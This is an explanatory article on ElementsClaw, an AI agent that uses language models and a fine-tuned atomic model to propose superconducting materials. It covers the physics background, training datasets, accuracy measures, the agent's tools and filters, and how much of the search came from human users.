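# How Alibaba's ElementsClaw agent searches for superconducting materials

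## Superconductors and why they are hard to predict

ElementsClaw is an AI agent that searches for new superconductors, materials that carry electric current without loss once they are cold enough. It combines large language models, which read scientific papers and plan the search, with an atomic model that predicts a crystal's properties from the kinds and positions of its atoms. Chemists then make and measure a few of the proposed compounds. Researchers at Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built the system with colleagues at Hupan Lab and Tsinghua University. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026), posted in April 2026 and since revised, reports four new superconductors, all of which work only within seven degrees of absolute zero. It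 has also circulated as *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, and the team took it to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *ElementsClaw*. DAMO announced the agent publicly on 3 July 2026. The academy calls it the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconducting materials, according to *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026).

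### Zero resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields

An ordinary wire warms up when current flows through it because the moving electrons scatter off vibrating atoms and impurities and lose energy. In a superconductor, this loss stops and the resistance falls to zero below a critical temperature, called Tc. A current in a closed superconducting ring then keeps circulating without a battery.

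The other defining property is the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor pushes a weak magnetic field out of its interior as it cools through Tc. A material that only had zero resistance would keep whatever field was already inside it. A strong magnetic response is better evidence than zero resistance that the bulk of a sample superconducts, because one thin, unbroken thread of a superconducting impurity can short-circuit the sample and bring its resistance to zero. The two methods also give slightly different critical temperatures. For one of their compounds, Li and colleagues found 6.8 K by resistance and 6.5 K by magnetism.

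Critical temperatures, measured in kelvins (K) above absolute zero (−273.15 °C), vary widely. The metal hafnium superconducts only below 0.12 K, magnesium diboride (MgB₂) below 39 K, and the copper oxide YBCO below 92 K, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can reach. Lanthanum hydride (LaH₁₀) superconducts at up to about 260 K (−13 °C), but only under more than a million atmospheres of pressure.

### What the theory covers

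In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the part of the theory that works, known as BCS theory after their initials. It rests on an attraction between electrons, which normally repel one another. An electron passing through a crystal draws the positively charged atoms slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and spring back slowly, so a patch of extra positive charge remains for a moment after the electron has gone and attracts a second electron. The two form a loose pair. At low temperature the pairs settle into one shared quantum state, and a collision can then slow an electron only if it supplies enough energy to break a pair. Heat supplies that energy, which is why superconductivity ends at Tc.

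Superconductors that work this way are called conventional. Their Tc depends mainly on three quantities: how strongly the electrons interact with vibrations of the crystal lattice (the electron–phonon coupling, λ), how fast the lattice vibrates, and how strongly the electrons repel each other. A standard formula gives Tc from these quantities. Physicists can calculate the first two from the crystal structure, but for the repulsion they usually use a customary value. Li and colleagues use 0.1.

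In unconventional superconductors, lattice vibrations do not seem to account for the electron pairing. The main families are the copper oxides, or cuprates; iron-based compounds such as FeSe; and heavy-fermion compounds such as CeCoIn₅, whose electrons behave as if they were many times heavier than normal. Many physicists suspect that magnetic fluctuations bind the pairs, but they have no agreed theory for computing the Tc of a new cuprate. Conventional superconductors can also have high critical temperatures, and LaH₁₀ has one of the highest known.

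News reports tend to treat conventional and unconventional superconductors as one case. Chang writes that scientists lack a "complete theoretical framework" for predicting superconductivity, and 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, a report for China Science Daily, attributes a century of trial and error to an unclear physical mechanism. That is fair for cuprates and similar materials, but the mechanism in conventional superconductors has been clear since 1957. For those, the difficulty is practical, because nobody has a quick and reliable way to calculate a critical temperature (Tc) from a chemical formula. The calculation has to start from a crystal structure, which someone must first have measured or guessed. It is slow and involves approximations, and a high calculated Tc does not guarantee that anyone can make the compound.

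ElementsClaw addresses the practical gap. Its physics training comes from calculations on conventional superconductors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its accuracy for cuprates and iron-based compounds.

### From a formula to a crystal

A chemical formula gives only the proportions of the elements. A crystal consists of a small box of atoms, called the unit cell, that repeats in all three directions. Its structure is the shape of that box and the positions of the atoms inside it. The same atoms can often form more than one structure, and chemists call these alternatives polymorphs. Graphite and diamond, for example, are polymorphs of carbon. Superconductivity can differ a great deal between polymorphs. Li and colleagues collected two published transition temperatures for zirconium ruthenium phosphide (ZrRuP), 3.7 K for a structure with a rectangular box and 11.6 K for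 one with a hexagonal box. A prediction for ZrRuP is therefore of little use unless it specifies the structure.

Solid solutions add a further difficulty. In these crystals, one element randomly replaces some of another, so a given site might hold magnesium in most cells and aluminium in the rest. *Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a Tc of 39.0 K for pure MgB₂, 38.4 K with aluminium on a tenth of the magnesium sites, and 34.3 K with 2% of the magnesium missing. Researchers often tune Tc by such doping, and more than half of the structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of published crystal structures, have some disorder. The atomic model in ElementsClaw takes one definite element at each site as its input, so it can only represent a solid solution as an idealized, ordered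 crystal.

Once the structure is fixed, physicists usually turn to density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for calculating how the electrons in a crystal behave. The exact quantum-mechanical equation involves the positions of all the electrons, and no computer can solve it for a real solid. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Sham showed that the lowest energy depends only on the electron density, which is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in the energy, which covers the subtler interactions between electrons, so physicists approximate it. The usual approximations work well for many metals but badly where the electrons strongly constrain each other's movements, as they do in cuprates. For La₂CuO₄, the parent compound of the first cuprate superconductors, standard DFT gives a metal,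 but the real material is an insulator.

Energy and electron density are only the beginning of a Tc calculation. Li and colleagues describe the full procedure for Zr₂VRe₃, a compound of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium that the agent had ranked highly:

1. They moved the atoms step by step towards their positions of lowest energy, until the force on every atom was close to zero.
2. They computed the vibrations of the lattice and the electrons' response to them, on a 4 × 4 × 4 mesh of wave vectors. A wave vector describes how a vibration changes from one unit cell to the next.
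3. They extracted λ and an average vibration frequency, and put both into the formula for Tc.

The second step takes most of the computation. A cell of N atoms has 3N distinct vibrations at each point of the mesh, and the program has to calculate how the electrons respond to them. Li and colleagues put the time for this compound at about two days, compared with less than two seconds for their trained models. At two days each, the 2.4 million crystals that ElementsClaw screened would take one such machine about 13,000 years. Research groups have done thousands of these calculations, but nobody does millions. The largest collection behind ElementsClaw's predictor covers 8,241 structures.

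Even a calculation that takes two days can be wrong. The calculation for Zr₂VRe₃ suggested it was a superconductor, but the sample the team made showed no bulk superconductivity, which the team attributes to the magnetism of the vanadium atoms.

### SuperCon and SuperCon3D

A model trained on past measurements can skip the two-day calculation. The main source of these measurements is SuperCon, which Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) publishes. SuperCon used to be a searchable database, but NIMS replaced the ageing application with a datasheet that it issues in numbered versions (Ishii, *Numerical Data Sheet for Superconducting Materials, MDR SuperCon Datasheet User's Guide*). *S2SNet* (2023), an earlier machine-learning paper, took 33,810 superconductors and their critical temperatures from SuperCon.

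SuperCon gives formulas and temperatures but no atomic positions, so a model that works from crystal structure cannot use it directly. Li and colleagues also found redundant records and labelling errors in SuperCon, and they used it for a side check instead of training their main predictor on it.

Chen and colleagues built SuperCon3D to supply the missing structures. They took about 33,000 SuperCon records and removed duplicates and non-superconductors, which left 11,949 materials. They then looked for each of these among 208,425 ICSD entries, matching on composition, crystal symmetry and the dimensions of the unit cell, and added some hydrogen-rich superconductors from the literature. After experts had vetted the entries, 1,578 remained. About 64% of them are ordered crystals. (The supplement to the ElementsClaw paper gives a different origin for the structures, the Materials Project, a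 database of calculated crystals. The account by the people who built the dataset is the safer one.)

An older dataset, *3DSC* (2022), is larger, with 9,150 materials in one version and 5,759 in another, but its structures are approximations. An algorithm produced them by artificially doping known crystals to match the formulas in SuperCon. SuperCon3D is stricter and leaves out many materials, so a superconductor can be missing from it even if it is listed in SuperCon or well documented in the literature.

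The press coverage of ElementsClaw confused these counts. Chang and 赵 both report that SuperCon has gathered only about 2,000 superconducting materials over the decades. The number comes from Li and colleagues, who use it for *ordered crystals*. The 29 April version of their paper, *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductors Discovery*, specifies that duplicates are excluded. The number is not quite a count of known structures either. *Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025) counts 1,017 ordered superconductors with a matched structure and 748 without one. The total, 1,765, is probably close to what "about 2,000" means.

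ElementsClaw produced 68,000 candidates, and Li and colleagues describe this as expanding the known superconducting space by orders of magnitude. The size of the expansion depends on the baseline. The list is 34 times as long as a baseline of 2,000 ordered crystals, but less than six times as long as the list of 11,949 distinct superconductors in SuperCon. The SuperCon total includes disordered crystals, which ElementsClaw does not handle. Both comparisons set predicted superconductors against measured SuperCon entries.

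All these collections also include too few materials that were tested and found not to superconduct, because laboratories seldom catalogue them. A classifier needs examples of both superconductors and non-superconductors. *S2SNet* combined 421 known superconductors with 1,264 crystals "without known superconductivity" from the Materials Project. Some of those crystals may superconduct, since the absence of a report can mean that nobody has cooled the material to test it.

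### How to read the accuracy figures

Five measures recur in the evidence on ElementsClaw. **Mean absolute error** (MAE) is the average size of the errors in predicting a number such as Tc, whether too high or too low. If three compounds have Tcs of 5, 10 and 20 K and a model predicts 6, 8 and 20 K, the errors are 1, 2 and 0 K, so the MAE is 1 K. A 1 K error matters far more for a compound with a Tc of 2 K than for one with a Tc of 90 K.

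The other four apply to yes-or-no predictions. Suppose that a classifier sorts 100 crystals, of which 20 really superconduct:

| | Superconducts | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier says yes | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Classifier says no | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

**Precision** is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. **Recall** is the share of real superconductors that the classifier labels "yes", here 16 of 20, or 80%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of non-superconductors that it labels "yes", here 8 of 80, or 10%.

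Most classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a material is classified as a superconductor. Lowering the threshold raises recall but lets in more false positives. The **area under the curve** (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen superconductor scores higher than a randomly chosen non-superconductor. For example, if two superconductors score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-superconductors score 0.7 and 0.2, the superconductor scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

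Precision depends heavily on how common superconductors are among the crystals tested, while recall, the false-positive rate and AUC do not. If the classifier in the table were run on 10,000 crystals of which only 100 superconduct, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would find 80 of the 100 and wrongly accept 990 others. Its precision would fall from 67% to about 7%.

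## How the agent plans a search and calls its tools

ElementsClaw applies several checks to its candidates: a predicted critical temperature, a yes-or-no classification, an estimate of stability and a search of published papers. A language model receives a request in plain words, chooses which checks to run, and uses the results to choose the next step. This makes ElementsClaw an agent rather than an ordinary program that runs the same checks in a fixed order.

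### From a request to a result

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software that turns some of that text into actions. The software gives the model the user's request and a description of each available tool, including its inputs and outputs. When the model writes a correctly formatted tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation. The model then calls another tool or answers the user. This loop can run many times for a single request.

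Li and colleagues print one such conversation in their supplement. The user began by asking the agent to run the classifier Elements-C on 981 crystals whose superconductivity was still unsettled in the literature. The agent loaded the structures, ran the classifier on each, saved the scores to a file and reported that 314 were positive. Elements-C produced the scores, and the language model only coordinated the steps. This matters for accuracy because a language model alone could only guess an unstudied crystal's critical temperature from text about similar ones.

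ElementsClaw is built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to files, the command line and other programs. Users extend it with "skills", written instructions for particular kinds of task. Li and colleagues cite OpenClaw but do not describe how they set it up. They name the language models that read papers (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for a second reading), but not the one that plans the search.

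### The four tools and the outside software

The team made four numerical tools by fine-tuning Elements, their one-billion-parameter atomic model. Fine-tuning means training a general model further on a smaller set of examples for one task.

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Elements-T | Crystal structure | Tc and related properties, such as the electron–phonon coupling |
| Elements-C | Crystal structure | Confidence, from 0 to 1, that the crystal superconducts |
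| Elements-E | Crystal structure | Energy, which the agent uses to judge stability |
| Elements-G | Chemical formula | A crystal structure |

Elements-G is by far the slowest of the four tools. It takes about five minutes to generate a structure for Zr₂VRe₃, while the other three assess that compound almost instantly. At five minutes each, generating 2.4 million structures would take one machine about 23 years. ElementsClaw's largest search therefore relied on crystals whose structures were already in databases.

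The agent also calls software that other groups wrote. Pymatgen, a Python library for analysing materials, compares a compound's energy with those of competing compounds made from the same elements. This gives the energy above hull, which is how much more energy per atom the compound has than the most stable mixture of its competitors. A compound with a high energy above hull tends to break up into that mixture.

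Matminer, another Python library, turns a chemical formula into a list of numbers, such as the average and range of its elements' atomic weights. The agent can use these lists to group compounds by chemical similarity. The lists don't include how the atoms are arranged, so two crystal structures with the same formula get identical lists. The agent used matminer to draw a map of the candidates and the Elements tools to predict superconductivity.

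### The two built-in procedures

Li and colleagues describe two ready-made procedures, which they call skills. The agent uses the first when the user supplies a crystal structure:

1. Elements-T predicts the critical temperature.
2. Elements-C gives its confidence that the crystal superconducts.
3. A third tool calculates the formation energy, the compound's energy relative to its pure elements. (The paper names Elements-G here, apparently a slip for Elements-E.)
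4. If the predicted Tc is above 4 K and the confidence is above 0.5, the agent calls the crystal a high-confidence superconductor.

The formation energy plays no part in this verdict, so an unstable crystal can pass.

The second procedure starts from a formula alone, and it does have a stability test:

1. Elements-G generates a crystal structure for the formula.
2. Elements-E estimates the formation energy and the energy above hull.
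3. The agent continues only if the formation energy is below zero and the energy above hull is below 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom.
4. Elements-T and Elements-C then assess superconductivity as before.

The result depends on the structure that Elements-G generates. If it produces the wrong polymorph, the other tools will assess a crystal that chemists may never obtain.

"High-confidence" is a generous name for anything above 0.5. Elements-C produces a raw score *s*, which can be any number, and the published figures fit the usual conversion to a confidence:

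confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of zero gives a confidence of 0.5, so the threshold accepts every crystal that the classifier rates as even slightly more likely than not to superconduct. Zr₂VRe₃ has a score of 4.238, which gives a confidence of 0.986. Molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂) would get the same label with a confidence of only 0.527 and a predicted Tc of 5.40 K.

The 4 K threshold is close to the boiling point of liquid helium, 4.2 K, but Li and colleagues do not explain their choice. The threshold applies to the predicted value, which can be far from the measured one. The agent predicted 6.91 K for Hf₂₁Re₂₅, a compound of hafnium and rhenium, and magnetic measurements later gave about 2.5 K. If the prediction had been accurate, the agent would have rejected this compound, which is one of the four superconductors the team reports as new.

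### The four stages of the search

The team combined these tools in a search with four stages:

1. **Screen and read.** Elements-T predicted Tc for about 72,000 known crystals. Language models then looked through published papers for evidence on the 1,524 crystals with a prediction above 4 K. This produced 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 non-superconductors and the 981 unsettled cases.
2. **Make a new classifier.** The confirmed cases of both kinds became training examples for Elements-C.
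3. **Choose chemical systems.** The agent ran Elements-C on the unsettled cases and looked for promising combinations of elements. It arrived at zirconium–vanadium–rhenium (Zr–V–Re) and hafnium–zirconium–rhenium (Hf–Zr–Re).
4. **Choose compounds.** Within these two systems, the agent looked for particular compounds to make, including some whose structures Elements-G had generated.

Elements-C did not exist during the first stage, so the agent could not yet use its built-in procedures in full.

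The team tested compounds from these two systems before searching the 2.4 million crystals, which produced the 68,000 candidates in the headlines. It used the laboratory results to decide what to look for in the longer list. Zr₃ScRe₈, which has the highest Tc of the four new superconductors, came from this later search.

### How the agent and its user chose the elements

The conversation in the supplement covers the third stage and shows how much of the plan came from the user. After the agent had found the 314 positive crystals, the user asked for promising three-element systems and a map of the results made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a flat plot. The agent chose to measure similarity using matminer's lists of numbers, drew the map, and marked off a region where high scores were common. It then counted the elements there. Zirconium appeared 37 times,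 boron 36, silicon 32 and rhenium 27, and the agent suggested looking at compounds containing zirconium.

The user accepted zirconium and asked which partner element gave the highest average score. The agent answered rhenium, with an average of 4.176.

This thin evidence was enough to suggest where to look first, but it does not show that zirconium and rhenium are the best pair. Zirconium led boron by a single count in a region that the agent had marked off itself, and the axes of a t-SNE plot have no physical meaning. Rhenium's average came from just two compounds, Zr₂VRe₃ and Zr₂₁Re₂₅, and sulfur's second-place value of 4.098 came from one.

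Next, the user dictated a series of filters, and the agent applied them in order:

| Step | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Positive according to Elements-C | 314 |
| Remove known superconductors and non-superconductors | 273 |
| Remove entries in the training set | 246 |
| Remove radioactive and toxic elements | 166 |
| Remove entries whose formulas do not match the official ones | 146 |
| Remove high-temperature and high-pressure forms | 139 |
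| Remove purely theoretical or hard-to-make structures | 139 |
| Remove structures that are unstable or missing in the Materials Project | 53 |

These filters removed five-sixths of the list without any new evidence about superconductivity. They mostly selected for compounds that are new, safe and practical to make. The last filter removed the most structures, 86. It applied to candidates from MPDS, a database of experimentally determined structures. The user required that the Materials Project also list each of these compounds as experimentally observed, so a real compound could be removed because the Materials Project had no record of it.

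The first filter found 41 known cases in a pool that was supposed to contain only unsettled ones, which is puzzling. It also seems to have compared structures, not just formulas. Li and colleagues describe the final 53 as not previously reported to superconduct, but four of their formulas (NbRu, TaRu, TaBRu and BW) also appear in the team's own list of superconductors from the literature. The predicted temperatures differ between the lists, so the entries are probably different structures, and at most the structures of these four are new.

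Finally, the user limited the choice to compounds containing zirconium or rhenium and asked for the three with the highest confidence. Fourteen compounds qualified, and the agent named Hf₂₁Re₂₅, Zr₂VRe₃ and Zr₂₁Re₂₅. The limit didn't change the result, because these three also have the highest confidence among all 53 compounds. Ranking all 53 by predicted Tc instead would have changed the top three to Nb₅N₆, Zr₂VRe₃ and NbP.

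The printed conversation ends there, with one compound of three elements and two compounds of two elements. According to Li and colleagues, the confidence ranking and the elements that occurred together led the search to the Zr–V–Re and Hf–Zr–Re systems.

### What "self-evolution" means

Li and colleagues say that ElementsClaw "achieves self-evolution", and *ElementsClaw*, the conference abstract, refers to "self-evolving workflows". In practice, language models extract labels from papers showing whether a given crystal superconducts, and a copy of Elements is fine-tuned on these labels. The resulting classifier, Elements-C, is added to the agent's tools and changes which candidates the agent selects.

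The process is useful because Elements-T was trained on calculations and Elements-C on reported experiments, but it is narrower than its name suggests. Li and colleagues describe the agent as "continuously" producing new capabilities, but they document only one new tool. They do not report changing the language models or the planning software, or retraining any tool on their own laboratory results, such as the failure of Zr₂VRe₃.

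It is also unclear how much of the fine-tuning the agent did by itself. The results section describes ElementsClaw as creating the classifier, but in the methods section the researchers write that they selected which version of the model to use. In the 29 April version of the paper, they also write that they built the dataset and divided it for training and testing. The statement of author contributions credits Mingze Li, Yu Rong and Songyou Li with performing the training. The agent may have started the training run, but people seem to have designed it.

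### What people did

Apart from building the system, people contributed to the search in at least four ways:

- They prompted the agent repeatedly. Li and colleagues show one sample dialogue for each stage and add that the real process involved "granular, multi-turn interactions". The third-stage conversation shows the user choosing the type of map, all the filters and the ranking rule.
- They checked by hand every superconductor that the language models had found in the literature. Li and colleagues do not describe an equally complete check of the non-superconductors.
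- They narrowed the final choice. Of the three compounds that the agent recommended, they made Hf₂₁Re₂₅ and Zr₂VRe₃ but passed over Zr₂₁Re₂₅, which is known to be difficult to synthesize. The agent's filter for hard-to-make compounds had let it through. For the later search of 2.4 million crystals, they used two criteria based on their experiments: candidates had to keep the rhenium-rich hexagonal framework of the earlier compounds, and the rhenium atoms had to stay in their places.
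- They made and measured the samples. Lihong Wang did this work under the supervision of Shifeng Jin. Hf₂₁Re₂₅ needed some trial and error, because melting the elements in the exact proportions of the formula also produced HfRe₂, a known superconductor that would have confused the measurements. The team tried five ratios of hafnium to rhenium and found that 1.2 to 1 gave the purest sample.

Li and colleagues contrast ElementsClaw with A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesizes materials, and present the agent as a complement that helps decide what to make. ElementsClaw did not operate any laboratory equipment.

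### Whether the AI found the materials autonomously

On the day of DAMO's announcement, *阿里达摩院：AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (ifeng Tech, 2026) reported that the AI had autonomously discovered four new superconducting materials. People did all the laboratory work, though the article's first sentence wrongly credits the agent with verifying the materials experimentally. Rong, who leads DAMO's work on AI for science, said more carefully in the same article that these are the first superconductors that an AI agent has discovered and experiments have confirmed.

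The paper's wording encourages the stronger reading. Li and colleagues call their approach "autonomously orchestrated" and describe the agent as "autonomously planning and executing a sequence of actions in response to user instructions". The phrase "in response to user instructions" is an important qualification. They also write in the introduction that the "entire process remains harmonized through human oversight and prompting". The abstract of the 29 April version included the phrase "human interactive discovery", which the revised abstract omits.

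"Autonomously" fairly describes how the agent carried out individual requests. It turned short instructions into working calculations and made some choices nobody specified, such as how to measure chemical similarity and which region of the map to examine. It also suggested zirconium on its own. But it did not find the four materials autonomously, because people set the direction at nearly every step the paper documents and decided which compounds to make.

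It is unclear how much the agent's planning added. A programmer could have written a script to run the same tools and apply the same filters, but Li and colleagues do not compare ElementsClaw with such a script or with chemists using the tools directly. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that the agent chose better compounds than its users would have chosen from the same predictions, though it clearly saved them from writing code.

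## The atomic model behind the tools

ElementsClaw ranks and filters predictions from Elements, a neural network with about one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Li and colleagues trained it in two steps. In pretraining, the network learned from 125 million crystals and molecules how atoms arrange themselves and what forces they exert on one another. Fine-tuning then turned copies of it into the four tools. The pretraining data contain no labels for superconductivity, and only a few thousand examples of superconductors are available. The team is betting that a network that already handles atoms in general will need far fewer examples to learn about superconductors.

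### A crystal as a graph of atoms

Elements takes in a crystal as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is an atom, labelled with its element. A link joins two atoms up to 12 ångströms (Å) apart and stores the distance and direction from one to the other. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a metal are about 3 Å apart.

Because the unit cell repeats in all directions, an atom near one face of the cell has close neighbours on the other side of that face. The graph therefore includes links to atoms in the 26 surrounding copies of the cell. These links connect only different atoms, so Li and colleagues add three links from each atom to its own copies, one along each edge of the cell. These "self-loops" give the network the length and direction of every edge, which determine the cell's size and shape. An earlier model, Matformer, used six such links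 per atom, but the team cut the number to three to speed up training.

The network links each atom to at most 20 neighbours, so its actual range can be shorter than the stated 12 Å. In a dense metal such as rhenium, several hundred atoms lie within 12 Å. If the program keeps the nearest 20, as such programs usually do, its links reach only about 4 Å. More distant atoms still have some influence, because the network passes information along the links in 12 layers. After one layer, an atom's record reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours.

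### Why predictions must respect rotation

The coordinates of a crystal's atoms depend on how the crystal is oriented, but its energy and critical temperature do not, so the predictions of these must stay the same when the crystal is rotated. This property is called invariance. Forces have a direction, so the predicted forces must rotate with the crystal, a property called equivariance. If the force on an atom points up and the crystal rolls a quarter-turn to the right, the predicted force must point right. A network without these properties built in would have to learn them from many rotated copies of each structure, and it could still predict two different critical temperatures for the same compound in different orientations.

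One solution that takes little compute is to use only distances and angles, which rotation does not change. Models such as EGNN do this, but Li and colleagues point out that this approach discards directional information. They chose EquiformerV2, an existing network that stores directional quantities at each atom and has a fixed rule for how each one turns. These quantities come in degrees. Degree 0 is a plain number, which does not turn, and degree 1 is an arrow with three components. Higher degrees describe finer patterns on a sphere around the atom, and degree *l* needs 2*l* + 1 components. Elements goes up to degree 4, which takes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 numbers. It keeps 200 such sets per atom, or 5,000 numbers.

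The standard operation for combining directional quantities is slow because the amount of computation grows with the sixth power of the highest degree. EquiformerV2 reduces this growth to the third power by first rotating each link onto a common axis. It also uses attention, a technique best known from language models, to calculate how much weight to give each neighbour's contribution.

### What the team changed in EquiformerV2

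Apart from the self-loops, Li and colleagues made two main changes to the body of the network. One helps preserve each atom's identity, which can fade as information passes through 12 layers. "Long-range residual connections" add each atom's initial record back in at the last two layers. "Long-range" refers to the distance between layers, not between atoms.

The other change is a coarser grid for applying the activation function, the step that lets a neural network represent more than straight-line relationships. Applying it separately to each component of an arrow would break the rotation rule, so EquiformerV2 converts the components into values at a grid of points on a sphere, applies the function at each point and converts the result back. Li and colleagues use a 2 × 2 grid of 4 points instead of the usual 18 × 18 grid of 324.

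They tested these choices on small versions of the network, training each for 15 passes through the data. The energy tests used half a million crystals. The self-loop test used crystals from GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of computer-generated materials, and measured how well the network recovered a structure that had been randomly distorted.

| Change | What the test measured | Without | With | Reduction |
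|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loops | Error in atom positions | 0.0772 | 0.0687 | 11% |
| Self-loops | Error in cell shape | 0.1412 | 0.1263 | 11% |
| Long-range connections | Energy error (eV) | 0.02197 | 0.02161 | 1.6% |
| 4 grid points instead of 324 | Energy error (eV) | 0.02224 | 0.02161 | 2.8% |

The self-loops make the clearest difference. The supplement describes the drop in error from the long-range connections as a "precipitous decline" in one passage and as "marginal but consistent" in another. The second description fits the number better. Li and colleagues report a single result for each version, with no repeat runs, so differences of 2 or 3% could be chance.

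The coarse grid cut training time from 11.7 to 9.8 hours and memory use by about a third. Its drawback, which the table does not show, is that the result depends on how the crystal is oriented relative to the grid. In theory, patterns up to degree 4 require at least 10 points in each direction to avoid this. By the formula in the paper, the four points all lie in a single plane. Elements can therefore preserve rotational symmetry only approximately. Li and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid filters out noise and prevents overfitting, but they do not report how much a prediction changes when the same crystal is rotated. Testing this would be easy, and useful for compounds whose predicted Tc is close to the agent's 4 K threshold.

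### The 125 million structures

Li and colleagues assembled 106.55 million crystals (85.1%) and 18.66 million molecules (14.9%) from public collections, for a total of 125.21 million structures. About 92% of the structures are out of equilibrium, meaning forces pull their atoms towards other positions.

| Source | Structures used (millions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | 100.8 | Crystals out of equilibrium |
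| Transition1x | 9.6 | Molecules in the course of chemical reactions |
| ANI-1x | 4.9 | Distorted organic molecules |
| PCQM4Mv2 | 3.37 | Stable molecules |
| NOMAD | 3.3 | Stable crystals |
| Alexandria | 1.4 | Stable crystals |
| Transition1x, low-force part | 0.79 | Molecules near equilibrium |
| GNoME | 0.5 | Stable crystals |
| JARVIS-QETB | 0.45 | Stable crystals |
| Materials Project (MPF) | 0.2 | Stable crystals |
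| OQMD | 0.1 | Stable crystals |

(The rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total.)

Four-fifths of the collection comes from OMat24, which Meta released. Its atomic arrangements were generated by randomly displacing the atoms of stable crystals, simulating atoms in motion, and keeping the intermediate steps of calculations in which atoms settle into place. The energy and forces for each arrangement come from DFT, so Elements inherits DFT's weakness in modeling materials such as cuprates.

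"Stable" is used loosely here. For Alexandria and OQMD, the team kept crystals with an energy above hull of up to 0.08 eV per atom, although the agent rejects generated structures above 0.05. For JARVIS-QETB and the Materials Project data, the team required only that the average force on the atoms be small. Small forces show that the atoms are near equilibrium, but a more stable alternative can still exist, as graphite does for diamond.

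The 2.4 million crystals that ElementsClaw later screened come from this stable part of the collection. Li and colleagues describe them as distinct, so removing duplicates probably explains much of the drop from 5.75 million stable crystals. Elements had therefore already trained on the structures that its tools later screened, but not on whether they superconduct.

### Removing noise and predicting forces

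Pretraining combined two tasks. For stable structures, the team shifted every atom and every edge of the cell by random amounts, typically about 0.3 Å, and trained the network to predict the shifts. To do this well, the network has to learn which distances and arrangements are normal for each combination of elements. For structures out of equilibrium, the team trained it to match the DFT values for the total energy and the force on each atom.

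Learning to undo an atom's small shift from its stable position is close to learning the force on the atom, because that force usually points roughly back towards the stable position.

The training program adds up the errors on both tasks and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total:

loss = L(positions) + L(cell) + 5 × [L(energy of molecules) + L(energy of crystals)] + 20 × L(forces)

Each L is a mean absolute error. Forces have the largest weight, but they do not necessarily count 20 times as much as positions, because the errors are in different units.

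The network calculates total energy by adding up a contribution from each atom. For critical temperature, the team changed the sum to an average. Describing the same crystal with a cell twice as large doubles the number of atoms and the energy in the cell, but the critical temperature must stay the same.

Elements has a separate output for forces. Many other models calculate forces from how the predicted energy changes as atoms move, which guarantees that forces and energies agree. A separate output is faster but gives no such guarantee. *Fine-Tuning Bulk-oriented Universal Interatomic Potentials for Surfaces* (2025) compared the energy curves of several pretrained models for pairs of atoms. The curves from eqV2, which like Elements uses the EquiformerV2 design, were notably rough despite the model's strong benchmark scores. Such roughness matters most in simulations of moving atoms, and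 less when ranking fixed crystals by Tc. Li and colleagues do not publish these energy curves for Elements.

### Does more data keep helping?

In another set of small-scale tests, Li and colleagues varied the training data. A network trained only on half a million OMat24 crystals had an energy error of 0.02161 eV. Adding molecules reduced this to 0.02112, adding stable crystals reduced it to 0.01930, and adding both reduced it to 0.01900, a 12% improvement. The team concludes that training on diverse structures helps the network generalize. However, each addition also gave the network more examples, so the benefit may come from quantity as much as from diversity. When the team doubled the number of OMat24 crystals to a million in a separate test, the error fell to 0.01825, lower than with any of the mixtures.

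Li and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, formulas for how the error falls as training grows:

- error ∝ D^(−0.51), where D is the amount of data
- error ∝ N^(−0.164), where N is the number of parameters
- error ∝ C^(−0.252), where C is the amount of computation

According to these formulas, doubling the data cuts the error by 30%, doubling the parameters by 11%, and doubling the computation by 16%.

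The formula for parameters has reasonable support. Across five networks with 28 million to 544 million parameters, the error fell with each increase in size, from 0.02161 to 0.01339 eV. The networks also differed in other ways, such as the highest degree they used, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

The formula for data is much shakier. The published results cover only three training sets:

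| OMat24 crystals | Energy error (eV) | Reduction from previous |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.03697 | – |
| 500,000 | 0.02161 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01825 | 16% |

The exponent of −0.51 matches the average slope across these three points, but the second doubling helped far less than the first, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the curves show an "absence of saturation". The largest of these sets holds less than 1% of the final collection, so the formula cannot show how much the other 124 million structures helped.

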